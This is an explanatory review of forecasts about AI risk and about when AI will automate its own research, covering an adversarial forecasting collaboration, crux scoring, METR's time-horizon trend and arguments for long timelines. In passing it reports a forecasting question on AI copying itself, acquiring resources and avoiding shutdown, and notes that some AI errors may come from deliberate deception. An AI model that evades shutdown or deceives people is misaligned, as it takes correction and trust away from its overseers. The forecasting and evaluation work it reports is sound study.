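The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out whether more time and better discussion would make a difference. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to establish what they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds. Its main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The project examined timelines as one possible source of the disagreement.

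The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, whom the institute expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The institute found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

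Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of the most promising into questions for forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and chose four questions for forecasts that took about an hour.

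The discussions did not bring the groups much closer. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each group gave much the same ones as the other side had.

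### How to score a crux

A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would have a large effect on the forecast, so a question can sound important and still be a poor crux. An invented example shows how to measure both uncertainty and effect. Anna gives a 60% chance that AI research will be fully automated by 2035, and Ben gives 10%. As a possible crux, they consider whether AI will complete month-long research projects unaided by the end of 2027. Anna thinks this is 50% likely, and Ben 10%.

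| Invented example: chance of full automation by 2035 | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| If AI does month-long projects by the end of 2027 | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| If it does not | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

Each person's forecast today has to equal the average of their forecasts under the two outcomes, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Anna's forecast today is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, and Ben's is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%.

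Anna's and Ben's forecasts would be closer together whether AI succeeded or failed, and closest if it failed. Ben's forecast would rise by 45 points if AI succeeded, which he considers unlikely. Anna's would halve if AI failed, which she considers as likely as not.

Calculating a single expected gap requires a shared probability for the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues get one by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is the square root of their product. Anna's odds are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9, so their shared odds are 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 25 = 27.5 points, which means that answering this question should remove 45% of their disagreement on average.

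The study's own scores use logarithms instead of percentage points. With very small probabilities, a doubling matters more than the number of points suggests. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% may be a serious change of mind, while one from 15% to 16% hardly matters. The distance between two probabilities, *p* and *q*, is

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The *value of information* of a crux is the distance that one person expects their own forecast to move. If U is the final outcome and C is the crux, it is

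P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues divide this by the highest possible score, which a question would get if its answer revealed the final outcome. Anna's crux scores about 30% of her maximum, and Ben's scores about 24% of his.

The second score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much closer two people expect their forecasts to become. It compares the distance between their forecasts today, summed in both directions as D(a, b) + D(b, a), with the distance they expect once they know the answer. On this scale, Anna and Ben's crux would remove about 56% of their disagreement. A negative score means they expect to end up further apart.

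### The best cruxes closed little of the gap

None of the questions in the real study came close to this. The strongest was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Counting its quick and longer versions together, this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other question was the best for more than seven pairs.

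For the pair in the middle of the ranking, it removed about 5% of the disagreement. The sceptic, under the alias Blake, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. A positive finding would raise Yael's forecast to 30.5% and barely change Blake's, widening their gap from 22.7 points to about 30. A negative finding would lower Yael's forecast to 19.4% and narrow the gap to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, which reflects their logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two gaps, weighted by the pair's combined 22% chance of a positive finding, gives about 21.7.

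The main effect of this crux would therefore be to reassure the concerned group if there were no positive finding. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of such a finding.

The question that mattered most to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would learn most if well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, halved their estimates of the risk. Sceptics would learn most if superforecasters raised theirs to at least 5%. The median sceptic would not react to the alignment researchers, so the question about them would be expected to widen the disagreement by about 10% for the middle pair. A change of mind among trusted colleagues may well indicate that good evidence has appeared, but this kind of crux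 leaves that evidence unspecified.

Some popular topics scored zero for the median member of both groups, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether AI would write successful apps and academic review articles by itself. The study had only 22 participants, so the order of many questions with middling scores could be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the code and the participants' forecasts, so others can recalculate the scores. A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

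Arithmetic partly explains the low scores. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts has to equal the present one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Several cruxes together might explain much more than any single one, but the organisers did not ask how participants would react to two or three surprises at once.

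Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. One sceptic, James, pointed out that AI could narrowly meet the METR criteria without harming anyone or being able to improve itself. Someone who already expects dangerous AI would probably imagine something much more alarming.

### What the study found out about timelines

The two groups largely agreed that what the study called powerful AI, which exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. The groups also agreed about some nearer developments. On the study's question about AI coding, which would be settled by 2030, the sceptics' median was 70% and the concerned group's was 65%. The sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving new mathematical problems,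 at 20% against the concerned group's 10%.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about what very capable AI would lead to. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". A forecaster can therefore expect very capable AI this century and still expect people to remain in charge for hundreds of years. Survey questions about capabilities alone would not reveal this combination of views.

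The sceptics' written reasons explain part of this delay. Some thought that AI would need fundamental breakthroughs, or that development would overrun its schedule as large projects usually do. Others expected robotics to lag far behind thinking, and companies to take years to adopt a new technology. They also expected that a long tail of important tasks would still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Xander, a concerned participant, pointed to a tenfold gain in efficiency every two years, with another tenfold increase from higher spending. Xander also argued that language models were becoming useful for more kinds of work as their training improved.

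Two of the study's cruxes concern the automation of AI research. One was whether AI would autonomously create and deploy new AI software by 2030. The median forecast was 10% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and everyone in the concerned group would be more worried if it happened. The other was whether the computing power needed to match the best performance in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both sides saw such a fall as a sign that AI was improving itself, and this question was among those most likely to bring their views closer together.

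Participants who agreed that an event would be important sometimes disagreed about what it would show. They also estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. Ten participants said that such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight that it would lower it and four that it would make no difference. Some took rapid growth as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was coming.

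Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the disagreement is not specific to AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. A reader commenting on the institute's summary suggested that the positions themselves might produce this difference, because people who predict a break with history have to explain how it will happen, while those who expect continuity can point to the past. The study did not test how the same people reason about other subjects, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

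### Reasons that other people can use

*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024), a forum post by a co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, argues that published forecasts seldom contain reasons a reader can use. The author considers the adversarial collaboration the best example available, but could not use its cruxes to update any model of the world. In the author's view, a usable rationale consists of facts with their sources, reasons that people on both sides have already argued over, and a model whose numbers a reader can change. The author found only two references in the collaboration's roughly 150-page report to any of four published models of AI's future, both to a podcast appearance by one of the modellers. The author thinks the two groups would have converged more if they had worked from such models.

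Nobody has tested that last claim, and FutureSearch sells the kind of forecasting the post recommends. The post's explanation for thin rationales is more convincing. Tournaments ask 30 to 50 questions because organisers need many results to identify the best forecasters, so a participant does better by spending an extra hour on a neglected question than by writing up one question thoroughly. Even in the adversarial collaboration, participants spent an average of about 55 hours on 38 questions.

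The post compares this with a 2019 experiment in which the blogger Scott Alexander had pairs of opponents write a joint summary of the evidence on a controversial question. Four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion, including one that examined the economic effects of automation. The opponents wrote their own summaries, whereas the institute's researchers wrote up the argument about AI risk. The pairs also chose questions that already had evidence to examine, such as whether eating less slows ageing, while no such evidence exists for the effects of AI that can do all research.

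One reader replied that rationales take a lot of effort to collect and that numbers can be useful without them. People rely on weather forecasts without understanding the models behind them because the forecasts have a good record. Long-range AI forecasts have no comparable record, but the reader thought they could still help identify large shifts in opinion and disagreements worth explaining properly.

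## The case for short timelines

Most people who expect AI to take over its own development within a few years start from a measured trend in what AI can do, most often METR's time horizon. They then argue that the skills AI is gaining make up nearly all of AI research.

### Reading a date off the trend

The plainest version of the trend argument in Field and colleagues' interviews came from Participant 1, the company scientist who proposed putting 40-hour tasks on a calendar. This participant used only measurements from 2024 onwards, because earlier models could do only very short tasks, and it is hard to time people accurately on those.

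The trend's starting year changes the forecast date considerably. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Five doublings from September 2025 would bring AI to 40-hour tasks in November 2026 at the faster rate (445 days) or May 2028 at the slower one (980 days). Participant 1's four-month doubling time gives spring 2027.

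So far, the faster rates fit better. METR's January table gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes at a 50% success rate, though a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March. The increase from 214 minutes to 16 hours is a little over two doublings in seven or eight months.

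METR can't follow the trend much further with its current tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Participant 1's 40-hour milestone is about 1.3 doublings beyond that limit, so AI may already have passed it, and no one could confirm it.

A 50% success rate also means that the system fails half the time. At an 80% success rate, the Mythos preview's horizon was just over three hours. On the same trend, reaching 40 hours would take about 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at four months each, so a company that needs reliable work would have to wait until summer 2027. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic similarly puts the doubling time at roughly four months and says that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. This follows from the trend at either success rate, provided the trend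 lasts until the end of that year.

Whether the trend lasts depends partly on money, chips and staff. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland explains why he does not extrapolate by calendar year. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and works at the AI Futures Project, which published it. He points out that investment and chip production cannot keep growing at their recent pace for many more years, and that a company like Anthropic cannot keep roughly tripling its research staff every year. If AI has not automated much research by the time this growth slows, he expects progress to slow too. Extrapolating by calendar year is therefore much more reliable for 2027 than for 2035.

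People who trust the trend also argue that earlier doubts about it proved wrong. In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, he says that every barrier people named to deep learning fell within a couple of years. Participant 10, who used to work at a frontier company, told Field that old objections "just turned out to be false". This is good evidence against confident predictions that progress will soon stop. It is weaker evidence that no barrier will hold, because people who won past arguments may remember the failed objections best. A list of barriers that sceptics had written down in advance would be a fairer test.

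The trend argument would be seriously weakened if several leading models in a row fell well below the trend line on a new set of longer tasks. Even if models stayed on the line, the argument would fail if long test tasks were poor substitutes for long stretches of real research.

### Why the trend might steepen

Lifland makes a more aggressive assumption than a steady doubling time. He gives a 90% chance that growth will be superexponential, meaning that each doubling will need less additional *effective compute* than the one before. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. When he worked on the forecast for *AI 2027*, he gave superexponential and exponential growth a 45% chance each.

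Lifland argues that if AI eventually does essentially every task better than the best human, it will succeed more than half the time on tasks of any length, so its time horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite at a finite date, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Lifland thinks this will happen gradually. He also argues that the later steps are easier. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many separate skills, whereas a system that can do a 100-year task can already plan, check its progress and correct its mistakes, and needs little more to do a 500-year one.

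The forecast depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Suppose effective compute keeps growing at a constant rate and the next doubling of the horizon takes four months. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, all the remaining doublings together take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. If each takes 99% as long, they take 400 months, or about 33 years.

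Lifland calls the shape of this curve very hard to set. He chose his numbers partly by estimating how difficult various jumps between task lengths would be, before looking at what those estimates implied, and partly by checking the numbers against past data. He would also expect AI's success rate to fall less steeply with task length as the curve steepens, but says this may not be happening yet.

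The interviewer, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, raised a problem with the end point. METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who completed it, and ignores how many people would have failed. If one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, and AI succeeds at it 30% of the time, AI's 50% horizon for such tasks is under an hour, even though it does far better than most people. A system could therefore outperform nearly everyone before its measured horizon becomes very long. Lifland prefers to assume that a typical person will finish any task eventually. This avoids the problem in theory, but nobody can measure how long a typical person would take on tasks lasting decades.

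The argument from infinity is sound if one accepts that AI will surpass people at everything. But it doesn't establish when this will happen, so someone who expects it in 2100 can accept every step.

### From coding to research

Even a reliable forecast of coding ability applies to research only if a model that codes well is also nearly good at research. Participant 1 thought so, describing a model that is really good at coding as "almost already very good at ML R&D". Seventeen of Field's 25 transcripts describe a similar progression, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then takes over parts of projects under their direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Participant 12, a professor, said that at that stage people become the bottleneck and companies will try to remove them.

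When work on the scenario began, Kokotajlo expected superhuman AI around 2027 for a related reason. Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at almost everything except long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress over many steps. Companies had put little training into that ability, he thought, so a few more tenfold increases in training might be enough. On this view, coding practice also teaches AI to divide up a problem, notice errors and change approach, because long programming tasks require these skills.

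Timelines depend heavily on what is left of AI research once AI can do the coding. Participants in 15 of Field's transcripts distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder. Lifland also separates the automation of coding from the automation of all AI research, and forecasts that coding will come first. He still thinks that going from automated coding to AI that surpasses people at everything could take only months or a year. One reason is that if AI masters coding soon, it will have done so with fairly little additional computing power and few new algorithms, which suggests that the rest may not need much either.

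There is indirect evidence that coding skill carries over. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) stresses that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, but he calculates from the figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's overall output. The calculation assumes that a line of code today is as useful and as concise as one written before 2025. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the true gain is smaller. Kwa also notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree.

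Doubts about AI's ability to code now look mistaken. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published soon after GPT-5's release, quotes Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that makes training data for automating software engineering. He said AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks autonomously. Within months, METR was measuring time horizons of half a day. Erdil's other claim, that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder, remains open.

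The same article describes RE-Bench, METR's test of AI on self-contained research problems. Models outperformed people during the first two hours and then fell behind. Charles Foster of METR warned of a big gap between doing well on this benchmark and automating AI research, because its problems are easy to check and require little knowledge of a large codebase. Newer models do much better on long tasks, but that only partly answers his objection, which is about the kind of task. The coding argument would fail if companies automated nearly all their programming and their models improved no faster as a result.

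### Research as a search

Participant 13, a professor, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, given enough computing power and effort. The professor based this view on how AI research works rather than on coding skill. Much of the research consists of choosing settings, many of them called hyperparameters, such as how large a model should be, how quickly it should adjust during training and what data it should see. Researchers try a combination, measure how well the resulting model performs, and try another. Participant 13 called this "a humongous search".

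According to this argument, AI doesn't need deep insight if it can try enough options and keep the best. Working systems already use this method. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that improves algorithms, including some used to train the models it runs on. Karpathy's set-up, in which an AI agent keeps revising and retraining a model, is a small version of the professor's loop.

Blind search soon becomes impossible, however. Ten settings with five possible values each give 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations, and testing each one may require training a model. An AI system doing research therefore has to guess which few hundred to test, much as a human researcher does. Language models may guess far better than older search programs because they were trained on the research literature.

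The argument also requires a trustworthy score that is easy to compute. Such a score exists for how accurately a model predicts text with a given amount of computing power. Participant 17, a PhD student, pointed out that there is none for an idea that might change the whole approach to building AI, because its value becomes clear only much later. The student still expected AI to find ways, within one or two years, to make the first stage of training significantly more efficient. The two views are compatible because training efficiency is easy to score.

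The share of AI research that an automated search could cover depends on how much progress comes from improvements that can be scored. If most progress does, Participant 13 can be right about automation even if AI never has a revolutionary idea. But if progress depends on occasional breakthroughs that look poor in early tests, an automated search would discard them.

### When models can judge their own answers

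Participant 1 also predicted that progress would speed up once AI passed a "bootstrapping level". A model reaches this level when it can evaluate and rank its own answers, which models could not do until fairly recently. It can then produce many answers, pick the best and learn from them without waiting for a person. Participant 1 considered human time a major constraint on progress and expected it to "drop out" at that point.

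Human time is scarce because few people have the necessary skill. Davidson, one of Forethought's interviewers, told Transformer that the top researchers who drive the biggest innovations in AI perhaps number only in the "double digits". A company can't hire a thousand more of them, but it could run thousands of copies of a model that matched them.

The argument depends almost entirely on how well the model judges. Ranking answers to a mathematics problem is much easier than ranking research plans, and errors accumulate when no person checks the work. If a model judges each step correctly 95% of the time and never catches its mistakes, it has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without one. A model that notices most of its errors would do far better, so correcting mistakes matters as much as ranking answers.

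Two of Field's interviewees said that AI can already generate plenty of ideas and that the hard part is rejecting the bad ones. Some recent evidence suggests that models are getting better at this. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 was on a par with human experts at research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The tasks had verifiable answers, so the result may not extend to the open-ended choices that the two interviewees had in mind.

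Even models with excellent judgement would still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Participant 1's argument would fail more completely if models' rankings of untested ideas kept turning out wrong when the ideas were tested.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has turned several of these arguments into a public forecasting model whose numbers others can change. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Reaching this milestone would not mean that all AI research was automated, because people might still choose the experiments.

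The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate coding completely. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

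Most of their reasons concerned METR's trend. New models had kept to the fast pace seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated AI research sooner than they did. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

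By August, the forecasters said that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method based on coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and now give it the most weight. In its simple form, the method subtracts one from the uplift, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

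The starting figure is very uncertain, and changing it moves the date by years:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Months to an uplift of 20 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR study | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median estimate | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 | autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its study understated the uplift because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may overstate it. In surveys of them, the estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but part of the increase may come from a change of method, since the first figure is a median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

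One reader of the August update objected that however much AI speeds up programmers, this does not show that it can work without them. A programmer who plans a component and asks AI to build it is still doing work the company needs. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift indicates how close AI is to doing all of it. This is plausible as long as each improvement removes some human work, but uplift could level off well before 20 if the last few tasks prove much harder than the rest.

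The forecasters' third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. They found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. Readers replied that a company can sell more AI without getting closer to AI that works on its own.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the methods all use the same model of how computing power and algorithms will improve, and the same people chose the numbers for each. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland chose his uplift numbers for the full model after seeing the results of the simple uplift calculation.

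The August update made the project's timelines slightly shorter overall. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 when they recorded their interview in late July. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered them to allow for factors it omits.

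Lifland also expects later dates than the model gives, because he thinks a shortage of training data could delay progress and he allows for undiscovered mistakes. He had also forecast a later date than the *AI 2027* model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly more demanding coding milestone. His median was 2030, which he now thinks was the better forecast. All of the August dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, so a delay imposed by governments would not prove them wrong.

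## The case for long timelines

People who expect late automation may think that AI will continue to lack abilities the work requires, or that capable AI will take decades to spread through the economy. These beliefs are easy to confuse because both imply that people will still do most jobs in 2045. Only the belief about abilities affects an automation timeline in the strict sense. Someone who thinks AI could do nearly all office work by 2032, but that hospitals and courts will not accept it until 2060, has a short timeline and expects slow adoption.

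### Better assistants but little full automation

Four of the eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 took a middle position, expecting AI assistants to keep improving over the next five years and to be helpful, but to take over few tasks completely. One of them pointed out that programming takes up a very large part of researchers' time, and expected the main gain to come from doing it faster.

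Two others were much more optimistic. They thought that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Based on how they described their own working time, such agents could automate at least half of it.

The remaining two were pessimistic, and thought assistants would help with easier programming but do little for research. One argued that research ability depends mainly on finding a simple truth in messy data, which is very different from predicting the next word. This researcher estimated that a coding assistant could make people at most 20% to 50% more productive, and called that estimate optimistic. Most of the eight stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions.

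Two years later, the evidence favours the optimists on writing code. Anthropic says Claude now writes most of its code. Kwa's estimate of researchers' overall gain is well above the pessimist's upper limit, although Kokotajlo's lower bound for the gain in coding speed is far below it. The middle group could still be right about forming hypotheses and interpreting results, which none of the eight expected AI to take over within five years.

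The pessimistic researcher who set the ceiling thought that agents able to replace people could break it and speed up AI research suddenly and substantially. A person working with an assistant is still limited by their own time, but an agent that replaces the person removes that limit.

### Five barriers from 2024

Owen's eight participants named five weaknesses that stood in the way of automating AI research. The table shows how many participants raised each one and how many of those expected it to ease substantially within five years.

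| Barrier | Raised by | Expected it to ease | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | An agent reports that a new method failed, and the researcher can't tell whether the method or the agent's code was at fault |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 | A researcher tells an agent to raise a model's score from 75% to 80% and leaves it to work out how |
| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 | A model can take in a whole code repository but makes poor use of it |
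| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 | Code for a graphics chip has to suit both the hardware and what researchers want to do with it |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 | Some new training methods work only at very large scale, so small models offer no example to copy |

Unreliable AI can take up more time than it saves. All four participants who raised the problem said that a researcher would have to inspect an unreliable system's work. One added that AI explained its code less well than a human engineer would, which slows the inspection.

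### Barriers named by people who trust scaling

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also paid for Owen's study, examined the broader question of what stops AI from automating most cognitive labour. For *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop with AISI's research staff. They identified eight indicators of progress and assessed the evidence for each as of September 2025.

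AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), a summary of the results, reports that most interviewees believed further scaling of large language models would be enough to produce such AI. Their list of barriers is more persuasive because they did not doubt language models in general. But the institute heard much less from people who think AI needs a fundamentally new approach, and they might have given stronger reasons for long timelines.

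According to AISI, AI does best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, because developers can then reward correct answers during training. Many decisions at work are hard to check this way. The results of a company's strategy may take years to appear, and even then it is hard to tell which decision caused them. AI also has trouble with tasks that last for days or weeks, and with messy surroundings where it must deal with people and unexpected obstacles. For example, when Anthropic put Claude in charge of a vending machine, the business made no profit.

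AI also makes mistakes and often states them confidently. AISI says some of these errors may come from training that rewards confident claims, or from deliberate deception, so they do not necessarily show a lack of ability. The remaining barriers are AI's difficulty adapting to a particular job and producing original insights. Most interviewees agreed that its failure to produce original insights of scientific value was a major shortcoming. Agents that write scientific papers had mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones.

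Some interviewees thought AI could never automate most cognitive labour unless it could keep learning after its release, but others disagreed. Heitmann and colleagues also leave open how much future progress will come from more computing power and how much will require fundamental research. The more it depends on research, the less reliable any predicted date is, because companies can't plan discoveries years ahead as they can chip purchases.

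### Which barriers have weakened

Long tasks are much less of a barrier than they were when AISI published its findings. AISI used a doubling time of about seven months for METR's time horizon, which implied that AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. It also said that people still did better on tasks longer than a few hours. METR has since measured faster doubling and much longer horizons.

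This is also indirect evidence of progress on long-context reasoning. A model can hardly finish a twelve-hour programming task without using what it has already read and done, so today's models are presumably better at this than 2024 models were.

Deep reasoning has improved sooner than two of Owen's participants expected. They described shallow reasoning as a barrier that would not ease much by 2029, and one of them, the researcher who gave the example of chip code, found GPT-4's reasoning "a little bit too shallow". By October 2025, AISI was describing AI as equal to human experts in some areas of mathematics and coding. The improvement is clearest where answers are easy to check.

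Open-ended planning has become easier for AI when there is a score to raise. Karpathy's set-up, for instance, is similar to the example of raising a score from 75% to 80%. It is weaker evidence about projects in which the researcher must first decide what to measure.

Reliability is still a common complaint. The Mythos preview's horizon at an 80% success rate is only a fraction of its horizon at 50%. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) note in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that business leaders often rank reliability above cost as an obstacle to using AI. Reliability was also the main concern in Anthropic's survey of 81,000 users.

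The interviews are weaker evidence of how much novelty is still a barrier, because AISI's experts were judging the systems of 2025. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, doubts that novelty is a separate ability. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she suggested that much human invention is noticing that a method from one paper is analogous to something else, and AI models have read far more papers than any person. If she is right, AI mainly needs to get better at picking the useful analogies, which is part of research taste.

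### Learning on the job

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, explains why many researchers consider continual learning the biggest missing ability. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Training changes the weights, but the company freezes them before release. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up saved notes, and correcting it does not change its weights.

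Companies can't simply leave a model's weights unfrozen, because training only on new material overwrites what the model knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The human brain avoids this because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that models' inability to learn on the job is a major obstacle to general AI and that nobody will remove it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. They argue that employees are valuable because they build on what they learn in a job, including things nobody wrote down. After a year, they are usually much more useful than in their first week. A model with frozen weights may start out knowing far more than any new employee, but a year of work does not change its weights.

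People who expect automation soon reply that developers can work around the problem:

- They can mix old material with the new during further training, so that the model forgets less.
- They can add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. This is cheap, but works only for small updates.
- They can give the model a longer context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Some windows now hold about 25 novels' worth.
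- They can let the model search a database for what it needs.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that scaling up today's systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues treat in-context learning and memory features as forms of continual learning that are already widely used, but note that changing a model's weights after release is still at the research stage. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether context and memory features can substitute for learning. An employer could test this by giving an AI system the same job for six months and checking whether it then does the work better than an identical system starting fresh.

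Researchers are also trying to solve the underlying problem. In Google's Nested Learning method, some weights change quickly in response to new information, while others change slowly and preserve old knowledge. HOPE, a model that uses this method, did better than standard models on several benchmarks. But Transformer reports that HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters (weights), compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. It also reports that Google did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made the model forget slightly less. He thought human-level learning would require AI to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve.

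Forecasts of when continual learning will be solved vary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Karpathy thought the field needed three to five more big papers. Even if Patel is right, an obstacle lasting several years would put full automation in the 2030s, not at the end of the century. Anyone who expects a much later date must also believe that continual learning will stay unsolved for decades, or that other obstacles will follow it.

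### Data that only real work supplies

AI may also lack a skill because there is not enough data to teach it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Cotra and the Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan debated how much this will slow AI down. Narayanan thinks AI will have to learn to handle unusual cases largely by doing real tasks in real organisations. The developer of a travel-booking agent, for example, has to wait until the agent has handled enough unusual bookings to learn from, and customers may refuse to use it while it still makes mistakes.

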